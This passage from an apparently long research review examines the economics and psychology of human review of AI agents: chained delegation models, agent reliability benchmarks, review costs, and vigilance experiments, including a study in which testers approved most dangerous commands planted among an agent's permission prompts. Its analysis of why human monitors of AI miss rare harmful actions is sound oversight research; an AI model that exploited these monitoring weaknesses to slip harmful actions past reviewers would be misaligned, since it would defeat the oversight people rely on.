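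The order of the steps also affects how much work is delegated. In another example, two steps suit AI fairly well and two suit it badly. When they alternate, the cheapest plan uses no AI and costs 28 units. Putting the two suitable steps next to each other lets the AI do both in one chain, which lowers the cost to 24.2 units. A firm could go from delegating none of its steps to delegating half of them by reordering the work, without any improvement in the AI.

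These jumps can add up to a gradual change across a whole economy. Demirer and colleagues show that their model is compatible with a smooth production function, the kind macroeconomists use. Firms differ in how well they deploy the same AI, so the economy's mix of labour shifts gradually as more of them find AI worthwhile.

### Evidence for chains

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in practice using two collections of workflows. The first lists the tasks of more than 850 US occupations, and they had GPT-5-mini put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order. The second covers 525 groups of business processes whose steps practitioners recorded in sequence. The team inferred from Anthropic's data on Claude conversations which steps people already use AI for.

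AI steps cluster in runs that average 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages are higher than when Demirer and colleagues shuffled the steps at random. Comparing similar tasks in different occupations, they found that a task is 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task next to it does. Once they controlled for the type of work, whether a task two places away involved AI made no detectable difference.

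The model also implies that firms use less AI where the steps suited to it are scattered. The data on business processes supported this, but in the data on occupations the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the business process data, which record the order of steps better. That explanation is plausible, but only one of the two datasets supports the prediction.

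None of these tests can reveal a jump, because they compare workflows at one point in time and don't follow them as AI improves. They also don't distinguish checked from unchecked AI steps, so two neighbouring AI steps look like a chain even if somebody reviewed the first before starting the second.

### When the last check fails

The model's main limitation is the assumption that a failure only means making another attempt. This suits drafting and analysis, where nothing happens until a person accepts the result. It doesn't suit a chain in which the second of five steps sends a payment, because a later check can't recover the money.

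The model also assumes that the final check always works. Suppose instead that the reviewer in the three-step example catches 80% of bad results. Because three attempts in four are bad, about 37% of the results the reviewer accepts are wrong. The measured human time falls from 15.6 units to 9.9 because the reviewer sends less work back, so a manager who looked only at hours would conclude that the chain was doing better than expected.

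### A worker's all-or-nothing choice

In Demirer's model, the firm decides how much to check. Often an employee decides instead, and the employer sees only how the work turns out. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, ask what a rational worker would do in that position.

The worker chooses *d*, the probability of delegating a task to the AI, and *s*, the effort spent checking the result. A worker who spots an error redoes the task by hand. For any given checking effort, the worker's payoff is

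*f*(*s*) × *d* + *g*,

where *g* is the payoff from working by hand and *f*(*s*) is the net gain or loss from delegating. This is a straight line in *d*, so the best choice is always at one end, as in Deming's rule for inspecting factory parts. If *f* is slightly negative, the worker delegates nothing, and if it is slightly positive, everything. Huang and colleagues call these switches phase transitions, the physicists' term for abrupt changes such as water freezing.

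With their default numbers, the worker's and the employer's interests diverge. The worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, a difference of 14. The employer gains 14 from a success and loses 12 from a failure, a difference of 26. Doing the task by hand takes the worker up to 5 units of effort, depending on the worker's efficiency, and a full check takes 1. The employer bears 30% of the burden of this effort.

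With these numbers, delegating without checking lowers the success rate by ten points, and the worker loses 1.4 as a result. A worker who needs more than 1.4 units of effort to do the task by hand is therefore better off delegating it unchecked. The employer loses 2.6 and recovers at most 1.5 in effort, so it never gains from unchecked delegation.

In one example, a worker can do the task by hand for 1 unit of effort but is bad at spotting the AI's mistakes. If the AI succeeds 67% of the time, the success lost by delegating without checking is worth 1.12 units of effort to the worker, who therefore does the task by hand. At 68%, the loss is worth only 0.98 units, so the worker delegates everything. The success rate on the job then falls from 75% to 68%, even though the AI has improved by one point.

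A worker may also skip a check that the employer would want. Suppose a worker needs 2.5 units of effort to do the task and would catch 23% of the AI's errors with a full check. If the AI is 65% reliable, that check is worth about 0.65 to the worker but takes 1 unit of effort, so the worker skips it. The check is worth about 1.5 to the employer, whose share of the cost is 0.3. The worker skips it without being lazy or misjudging the AI's reliability. If the employer can observe checking, it can pay for it, and Huang and colleagues find that such rewards make checked delegation more common.

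The jump depends on the model being linear in *d*. In an extension, Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the square of *d*, which smooths the transition because some workers then delegate only part of their work. Workers would still over-delegate in some cases. Variation among workers would also make a firm's total delegation rise more gradually than any one worker's.

Huang and colleagues fitted the model to one clinician who had diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI. The clinician matched experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases without AI and 39.5% with it, but took about a third less time with AI. The AI alone matched experts in 36.8% of cases. Huang and colleagues estimate that the clinician noticed about 9% of the AI's errors and would do better working without it. They present this as an example of how to fit the model, and data from one clinician can't establish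 whether people switch abruptly to delegating.

AI companies also influence how far a user's delegation can jump. In *Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026), a provider sells products in tiers, each with a price, an interface and a ceiling on autonomy. The user's payoff is again linear in the share of work delegated, so each user delegates either nothing or as much as the product allows. Users who gain more from delegation buy higher tiers, so the market as a whole covers many levels of autonomy. Caro-Burnett also scored 35 selected AI configurations with ChatGPT's help and found that those with more autonomy tended to have richer controls. The correlation was 0.90 among the 14 general commercial products but 0.55 across all 35.

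### Checking as the scarce resource

Catalini and colleagues offer a rival account, in which the supply of people who can verify the work limits safe delegation. Work that is cheap to automate falls in a "safe industrial zone" if people can afford to verify it and in a "runaway risk zone" if they can't. Two other zones contain work that is hard to automate.

On this account, chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first because a person can judge the results in seconds. As agents take on longer jobs, which need more time and expertise to verify, more of their work falls in the risky zone.

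Chaining could ease this shortage. If checking a run of steps takes no longer than checking a single step, then at 99% reliability a reviewer who checks runs of 99 steps gets through about 37 times as much work as one who checks every step, even after allowing for rejected attempts. Demirer and colleagues make this assumption to keep the notation simple, and they note that chaining still saves time if longer chains take only a little longer to check.

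The most efficient run is much shorter, however, if each step adds even a little checking time. Suppose each step adds a tenth of the basic checking time. At 99% reliability, the most efficient run falls from 99 steps to 27, and the reviewer gets through only about six times as much work as when checking every step separately. At 90%, the most efficient run is 6 steps. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% therefore makes runs about four and a half times as long, whereas the original formula made them more than ten times as long. Much of the disagreement between the two accounts is thus about how fast checking time grows with the length of the work, which can be measured.

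The supply of reviewers matters too. In the long-run version of Demirer's model, a firm stops paying for the skills that automated steps used to require, because the worker needs only enough skill to check the last automated step. If finding the flaw in a report takes an experienced analyst, no longer paying for those skills makes the check worse. Catalini and colleagues have a similar worry about firms that automate junior jobs.

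### How fast reliability is rising

A reliability threshold matters only if agents are approaching it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. They used GAIA's 165 research and file-handling tasks and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, simulated software faults and asked the agents how confident they were.

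Accuracy rose considerably over those 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Newer models stated their confidence more accurately and broke fewer rules, but they still often failed at tasks they had solved on another attempt.

Rabanser and colleagues separate reliability from accuracy, so their score is not the *q* in the models above. They measure the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent can therefore get much more work right while its consistency score falls. Their finding is a good reason to doubt that agents have become predictable, but it doesn't show that *q* has stayed the same.

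*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) is more encouraging. It finds that when tasks are within a model's reach, newer generations solve them more often on repeated attempts. This held on every benchmark in the study except HealthBench, a test of medical answers. The gains were larger on harder tasks in tests of hacking, advanced mathematics and command-line work.

Even strong agents' results vary from one attempt to the next. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on programming in a game engine, reports that success falls by about 31 points when agents must succeed on all five attempts rather than at least one. On the engineering tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 solved 47 tasks at least once, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks on all five attempts, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. A firm that checks several attempts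 and keeps the best might prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while a firm that wants to stop checking might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. It succeeded on 58.3% of attempts and got 46.9% of the tasks right all 20 times. If it had had the same chance of success on every task, it would almost never have got one right all 20 times. Its failures were concentrated in particular tasks, so a firm could delegate the dependable ones first and add more as models improve, which favours a gradual rise in delegation rather than a jump. But 20 successes in a row show only that the success rate on a task is probably above about 86%, and many of the break-even points in the previous section are far higher than that.

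Reliability also depends on working conditions. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares clean tasks with versions that contain ordinary hazards. The five models that did best on the clean tasks fell from 92.9% on those tasks to 46.3% on the versions with hazards. If each task were a step in a chain, the lowest-cost interval between human checks would drop from about fourteen tasks to one, so a firm that set its policy from the clean results would delegate far too much.

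The chaining model also assumes that the chance of an error stays the same throughout a run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from a first mistake. So when *q* comes from short tests, −1/ln *q* overstates the optimal run length. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) finds that reliability is uneven even on elementary questions and warns that a basic mistake can ruin a longer task.

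Firms could delegate more selectively if agents' stated confidence showed which results were likely to be wrong. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), agents succeeded on 93% of runs of a test of reproducing published research, but their average stated confidence was only 32.1%. A firm that sent every low-confidence result to a person would review a lot of correct work.

### Telling a jump from a steep rise

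To tell a threshold from smooth growth, researchers would need to follow one kind of task at one firm as reliability improves, and record how much of the work runs without review. If the chaining formula for identical steps is right, the length of unreviewed runs should grow in proportion to one divided by the error rate. If there is a threshold, the amount of review should stay flat over a long stretch of improvement, then fall sharply after a small further gain in reliability. A chart with reliability on a linear scale could mislead, because the smooth formula also rises steeply near 100%.

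Averages over many users can hide jumps. The gradual rise in auto-approval among Claude Code users could come from each person slowly delegating more, or from people switching from almost nothing to almost everything at different times. Records of individual users would distinguish the two explanations. If Huang and colleagues are right, most people should delegate either almost nothing or almost everything for a given task.

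Researchers would also have to rule out other causes of a jump. Anthropic's change of default in August 2026, for example, could suddenly increase unreviewed work without any change in the AI's error rate. A price cut that leaves reliability unchanged would be a useful test. It should make no difference in Demirer's model, which already treats the AI's time as free, but Catalini and colleagues would expect it to increase unverified work.

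A new model version that performs worse on some task would be another test. If firms follow a break-even rule, they should resume review at about the level of reliability where they dropped it. If they have lost the people who could review the work, they may keep delegating.

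## What human review costs in time and money

The cost of review, which the models so far treat as a known number, combines the minutes a reviewer spends reading, the delay while an agent or a whole project waits for an answer, and the interruption to the reviewer's other work. Researchers have timed the reading with some care, at least for office work. Their evidence on delay comes mostly from timestamps on software changes, which mix waiting with other things. The effect of interruption is still largely a guess.

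### Checking office work

The best measurement of reading time comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company OpenAI. The team collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and film editors. Other experts in each occupation then compared AI models' work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. For 220 of the tasks, the team calculated how much time and money a model saves, with and without counting a person's check of its work.

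Doing a task by hand took an expert 404 minutes on average, worth $361 in wages. Checking a model's version took 109 minutes, worth $86. If the model's version isn't better than the human one, the calculation assumes that the expert discards it and does the whole task by hand. The expected time per task is therefore

model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time by hand,

where the win rate is the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's version. The table gives the speed and cost advantage over an expert working alone, so a figure below 1 means that using the model wastes time or money.

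| Model | Win rate | Speed gain, no review | Speed gain, with review | Cost gain, no review | Cost gain, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 5,172× | 0.90× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1,265× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 480× | 1.13× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 474× | 1.18× |

GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes per task, review takes 109 and redoing the failures takes an average of 246, for a total of 360 minutes. A firm that used the output unchecked would save about 400 minutes per task. Review uses up 27% of that saving and redoing the failures uses up 62%, which leaves 11%. Most of the lost saving therefore comes from the model's failures, although a firm that skipped review wouldn't know which tasks to redo.

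The expert could instead ask the model to try again until the result is good enough. This raises GPT-5's speed gain to 1.39 and its cost gain to 1.63, and review then takes up nearly all the remaining time. Patwardhan and colleagues think these figures understate the gains, because a professional would improve the instructions after each failure and get quicker at checking.

The assumption that experts redo every failure is also pessimistic. When other experts looked again at a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated only about 29% of its deliverables as bad or catastrophic. They preferred the model's version in 23% of cases and found the rest acceptable but weaker than the human's. If experts redid only the bad and catastrophic ones, the speed gain would be about 2.2x, and review would take nearly 60% of the total time.

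About 3% of GPT-5's failures were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a mistaken diagnosis. These made up at most 1.8% of all its outputs. The savings in the table don't account for the damage from such errors. By the break-even rule, an $86 review that caught all of them would pay for itself on those errors alone if each one cost about $4,700.

The 109 minutes comes from software that tracked the graders, but a review at work may take more or less time. Graders had to compare at least two versions and had not seen the task before, whereas a manager usually has one version and knows what it is for. The experts themselves estimated how long the task takes by hand, and colleagues checked the estimates. The calculation also assumes the grader's verdict is correct, but two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

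The calculation does not include the time firms spend reviewing their human employees' work. If every human deliverable also needed a 109-minute review, GPT-5's speed gain would rise only from 1.12 to 1.20.

Patwardhan and colleagues presented *GDPval* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 with the same review times and savings, but their poster reports that the best model now matched or beat the human expert on about 74% of tasks. GPT-5's 39% excludes ties, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If reviewers accepted 74% of deliverables and still spent 109 minutes on each, the work would go about 1.85 times as fast as the expert working alone, and review would take half the total time, compared with 30% for GPT-5. With the same review time, even a model that never failed would be only about 3.6 times as fast as the expert.

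These figures support the premise that review becomes the main obstacle as models improve, but they depend on review time staying the same. Good work may be quicker to approve, or its few remaining flaws may take longer to find.

### Developers who misjudged their own time

A firm that estimates the cost of review by asking staff how long they spend on it might get badly wrong answers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had increased their time by 19%.

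That 19% covers everything a developer did on a task, including writing instructions, waiting for the AI, and reading and fixing its output, so it doesn't measure review time alone. It also reflects tools from early 2025.

Improved AI tools made a follow-up trial harder to run. METR (2026) recruited 57 developers, but 30% to 50% of those it surveyed held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. It now estimated a speedup of 18% for the original developers and 4% for new recruits, but neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. Some developers also worked on something unrelated while the agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken, and any attempt to time the review of an agent's work will face the same problem.

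### Software changes that nobody reviews

Public software projects record who commented on each pull request, so researchers can count reviews without surveying developers. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines about 33,600 pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Only 15.9% had a human recorded as taking part in the review. About 23% had only automated reviewers, and about 61% had no recorded review.

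These figures probably overstate how much code goes in unread, because maintainers can read and accept a change without commenting. They also include submitted changes that never became part of the software. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a lower figure, with 61.4% of agents' pull requests lacking a human review. That matches the share above with no review of any kind, so it probably leaves out changes that only automated reviewers examined.

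Projects seem to choose which changes to leave unreviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looks at projects that accept some changes without review. In these projects, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of their changes that reorganised existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type. This roughly fits the break-even rule if an error in a test does less harm than an error in the product. But a bad test can also let later errors through, so the harm may be larger than it looks.

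The same research gives some evidence against the claim that review keeps declining. The share of agents' changes merged without review fell steadily over the period, while the share for human changes stayed flat. If better agents had simply led projects to check less, the agents' share would have risen. Projects may have begun giving agents more important work. Or automated reviewers may have done more of the checking, in which case human review may not have grown at all.

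Agents' changes don't seem to wait longer than human changes either. Their median time to merge was shorter in every month that *3100 Opinions* covers. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also finds that they generally merge faster, but calls the overall differences in merge time, number of files changed and number of comments negligible. Quick merging isn't evidence of quick review, because changes can be merged without being reviewed.

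*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. If each round takes equally long, a review that costs $3 for human-written code would cost $3.35 for AI-generated code, which barely changes the break-even point. Reviewers may also be choosing the riskier AI-generated changes to review, and those would need more rounds whoever wrote them.

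Evidence from inside companies is less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, summarises data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers got more done, but review time and the number of bugs per developer both grew several times faster than those gains. Faros AI sells software that helps managers find bottlenecks in engineering teams, so it benefits when companies worry about review. Still, companies often require a colleague's approval before a merge, while volunteer projects can waive it, so it would be unsurprising if review queues grew in companies and not in public projects.

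### Waiting and interruption

Most records of code review measure elapsed time. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), for example, measures the time from when an agent opens a pull request to when someone merges or closes it. If a change sits for two days before a colleague spends ten minutes on it, the recorded time is two days. This may be a fair measure of the project's delay, but it indicates little about the reviewer's workload.

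Even the delay from human review is hard to isolate. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, measures the time from opening a pull request to the first approval by someone other than its author. Developers may open a request before the work is ready, so this interval can include time spent writing the code. The researchers had to ask the engineers, of whom there were only two, how closely they read agents' changes.

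Anthropic's estimate of how long its Claude sessions sit idle comes closer to measuring the delay from human review, but it overstates that delay because people increasingly run several agents at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, find that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, manage three or more agents simultaneously at some point each week. A better measure of the delay would be how much sooner a project finishes if reviewers respond immediately. A firm could measure this by randomly assigning on-call reviewers to some projects.

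Running several agents reduces idle time but increases interruptions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. Someone whose agents complete four such tasks in a day can therefore expect at least two interventions, plus any for tasks that fail.

A count of interventions doesn't show how long people take to get back to what they were doing. If a three-minute review at $60 an hour also leads to two minutes of lost concentration, its cost rises from $3 to $5. For $500 errors and a reviewer who catches 80% of them, that lowers the break-even reliability from 99.25% to 98.75%. With ten minutes of lost concentration, it would fall to 96.75%. A firm that loses ten minutes per review could therefore stop reviewing at more than twice the error rate of an otherwise identical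 firm that loses two, but managers mostly have to guess how much time is lost.

### When the AI costs more than the reviewer

In the GDPval tasks, GPT-5 produced a deliverable for about 76 cents, and checking it cost 113 times as much. If that ratio were typical, firms could ignore the cost of the AI and consider only people's time, as Demirer and colleagues do in their model of chains.

AI use at OpenAI is no longer cheap. By mid-August 2026, the company's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. By October the median had reached $2,400, according to OpenAI's November update, as summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the top researchers' use at up to $23,000 a day. The fourfold rise in the median fits Emberson's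 estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

The median spending of $2,400 a day comes to $576,000 over 240 working days, which is more than most firms pay anyone. OpenAI's researchers each ran their agents for an average of 45.6 hours a day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. At the median spending, that is about $53 per agent hour, slightly more than the $47 an hour that GDPval's reviewers cost. The average cost per agent hour is probably higher, because a few very heavy users raise average spending above the median.

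OpenAI pays less than list price to use its own models, though it could otherwise sell some of that computing capacity to customers. Its researchers are also among the heaviest users of AI. An insurance office that drafts letters with AI is probably much closer to the GDPval figures.

Checking an agent's work early is more worthwhile when the agent is this expensive. If an agent costs $53 an hour and a researcher costs $300 an hour, a three-minute check one hour into an eight-hour run costs $15. If the agent has already gone wrong, stopping it then saves $371 in computing. A researcher who notices 80% of these errors would recover the cost of the check if about 5% of runs went wrong in the first hour. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October, so early mistakes could well be that common.

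High spending on agents also suggests that a firm values speed highly. The Rundown AI describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the most advanced agents. People who value agents that highly are unlikely to drop an approval step to save $15 of a colleague's time, but they might well drop it to avoid waiting overnight for an answer.

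## Experiments on people who monitor reliable machines

The break-even calculations so far assumed that a reviewer's detection rate stays the same as the agent improves. If people notice a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, higher reliability reduces the benefit of review by more than the drop in errors alone would. In the example with $3 reviews and $500 errors, a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 40% would lower the break-even reliability from 99.25% to 98.5%.

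Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s, mostly with radar screens, X-rays and cockpit instruments. They have found that people get worse at watching over time, search less thoroughly for things they seldom find, and stop checking a machine that seems to work. One reviewer can have all three problems at once, but the remedies differ. For example, a break may help a tired reviewer, but errors will still be rare, so the reviewer may still search less thoroughly for them.

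### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter published by the US National Academies, reports that they were well trained and clearly motivated, yet missed more blips the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

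Mackworth published the results in 1948. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white dial, one step per second. The pointer skipped a step on average no more than once in a hundred steps, and participants had to report each skip. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Detections fell after the first half-hour and stayed low, but people who took the break recovered completely.

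Shalev calls the fall drastic, while *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts it at about 10% over the first half-hour, followed by a slower decline. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15.

One group of Mackworth's participants received a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder, and their detections rose sharply. Shalev concludes from the whole study that people cannot maintain performance over long periods. The telephone result suggests that this conclusion needs qualifying, since a phone call would do little for someone who was simply worn out.

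Researchers still disagree about what declines. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this work, traces the dispute to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that they become less able to tell signals from other events. A third possibility is that people stop looking. Someone who looks away misses signals but also raises no false alarms, so in the data inattention looks like reluctance to report. A user of an AI agent does the equivalent by approving a request without reading it.

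Monitoring for a long time may, by itself, cause only a modest decline in performance for someone reading text on a screen. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies and found that when the signal didn't move, performance declined only slightly, and almost all of the decline came in about the first 35 minutes. Teichner attributed the larger declines with moving signals to eye fatigue. However, the data were poor, because few experimenters had established how visible their signals were to a fresh observer and most gave participants too little practice.

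People who monitor complicated displays don't always get worse over time. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. Reviewing an agent's code or correspondence is probably more like this than like watching a clock. So if reviewers catch as many errors late in the day as in the morning, a manager still can't conclude that they catch most of them.

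### Why people miss rare errors

Rarity causes people to miss targets even when they have just started searching. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in a hundred did.

The effect seems to apply to each kind of target separately. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise. But if the pattern holds for AI agents, a reviewer who is good at catching an agent's frequent formatting mistakes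 could still miss the one time it deletes the wrong file.

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) summarises the usual explanation for why people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. False alarms typically fall along with correct detections, which suggests that people demand stronger evidence before they report a target. They also stop searching sooner when they don't find one.

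Demanding stronger evidence can be rational, as a standard model called signal detection theory shows. Suppose each action gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it looks. For harmless actions, these impressions follow a bell curve centred on 0, and for harmful ones a bell curve centred on *d*′ (called sensitivity), both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer refuses any action that looks more suspicious than some threshold. If a share *p* of actions is harmful and every mistake counts equally, the threshold that gives the fewest mistakes is

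*d*′/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / *d*′.

The table gives the results for a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.

| Share of actions that are harmful | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

This reviewer is equally alert and skilled in all three rows. The detection rate falls because, when nearly everything is harmless, a suspicious-looking action is probably harmless too.

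A firm usually cares more about a missed error than about a needless refusal. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best threshold when 1% of actions are harmful is the same as when 50% are harmful and both mistakes are equally bad. The reviewer again catches 84% of harmful actions, but also refuses 16% of harmless ones, or about 19 needless refusals for each harmful action caught. Reviewers may not share the firm's priorities. A reviewer who annoys colleagues with every refusal and seldom hears about misses has good reason to set the threshold high.

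Some misses in the laboratory are slips. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people who rarely see a target start responding faster, and that they missed fewer targets when they could correct themselves. An undo button or a short delay before an approval takes effect would catch such slips. Neither would help people who never looked in the right place, and *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most errors to that failure. In radiology, eye-tracking research attributes more than a third of missed cancers to an incomplete search.

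Radiologists are experts and the stakes are high, yet screening still misses 20% to 30% of breast cancers, according to a Scientific American essay on this research, *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. The essay estimates, from a specially chosen set of cases, that rarity may account for about half of those misses. It also says that reminding oneself how important the target is does little good.

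### Trust in a machine that usually works

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, and then leave a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. That person gets less practice at taking over as the automation becomes more reliable.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that trust in automation makes people worse at catching its failures. Forty people took part in two experiments, with four half-hour sessions on a flight simulator. In the main version, they steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with faults on the gauges, and they had to catch any fault it missed. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer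 of its failures than people whose automation alternated between low and high reliability.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute block. For some people the automation always caught 14 of them (87.5%), for others it always caught 9 (56.25%), and for the rest it alternated between the two. People had ten seconds to notice each fault the automation missed. After the fourth block, people with the alternating system were catching more than 80% of these faults, while detection stayed low in the two groups with constant reliability. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off without warning, and those two groups improved but still didn't catch up with the alternating group.

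Among people using automation of constant reliability, the level of reliability made no significant difference to their performance. The worse system failed seven times in each block and the better one twice, yet people did about equally badly with both. This is evidence against the simple rule that people catch a smaller share of errors as a machine improves. It suggests that people form an opinion of the machine early on and stop updating it. But the experiment divided 24 people among four conditions, so it could have detected only a large difference, and the better system's 87.5% reliability is far below the level at which most firms would consider dropping review. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that complacency could also limit performance with automation that works 99% of the time or more.

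In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people caught failures very efficiently regardless of the automation's reliability. Complacency in the first experiment therefore arose largely because people were attending to their other tasks. This is a problem for anyone who plans to supervise ten agents at once. The fan-out formula treats attention as time that a supervisor can divide among agents, and does not account for errors the supervisor misses in one agent's work while attending to another's.

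Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at coping when the automation fails. The harm was most likely when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do, and AI agents do much more than choose. Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 20 studies of machines that help people diagnose problems, and found that an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than no aid. Above that level people generally did better with the aid, so complacency reduces the benefit of a good machine without cancelling it. People failed to watch Parasuraman's worse system closely even though its reliability was below 70%.

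### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The study behind Claude Code's new default applies this kind of experiment to AI agents. Its 1,053 paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among their routine prompts. Anthropic's research vendor hadn't told them which behaviour it was measuring. The vendor changed only the text of the prompt, so approving a dangerous command did no damage. With a sample this large, the refusal rate has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

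Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as setting in over time. The experiment suggests that this is the smaller part of the problem. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it only about 17% of the time, so about 83% of the dangerous commands would still have got through even if everyone had stayed as fresh as they were at the start.

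The later fall to about 5%, after 50 or more prompts, may also be partly due to differences between testers, unless the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click, or may have had tasks that needed more commands.

It would also help to know how often the testers refused harmless commands. Suppose they refused 3% of them, the rate at which Claude Code's real users refuse permission prompts in general. Their sensitivity would then be about 0.8, compared with 2 in the example above. To catch 80% of dangerous commands by being more suspicious, they would have to refuse about 52% of harmless ones. No one would put up with an agent that stopped so often.

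A sensitivity of 0.8 could mean that the testers read the prompts but couldn't tell which were dangerous. They may instead have skipped most of the prompts, since a tester who judged perfectly but read only one in seven would also catch about 14%. Clearer prompts or more expert reviewers would help if the testers couldn't recognize the danger, while fewer prompts would help if they weren't reading them all. Recording how long each tester looked at each prompt would help distinguish the two explanations.

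The study's limitations probably bias the detection rate in different directions. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they knew less about which files mattered, which probably lowered the rate. But a planted command unrelated to the task should be easier to notice than a genuine mistake, which tends to look like a plausible next step.

Anthropic published the result to support a change to its own product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The study is good evidence that a person clicking through a stream of routine prompts provides little protection, but weaker evidence about reviewers whose job is to read a few important requests.

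### Breaks, second readers and planted errors

Between 1961 and 1962, the US Army paid for a series of experiments on keeping monitors alert. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) reports 14 experiments with about 600 National Guard trainees. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth facing a circle of 20 lamps that flashed in turn, 240 times a minute, and pressed a button whenever a lamp failed to light. A lamp failed 24 times an hour (once in 600 flashes) in one version and 6 times an hour (once in 2,400) in another.

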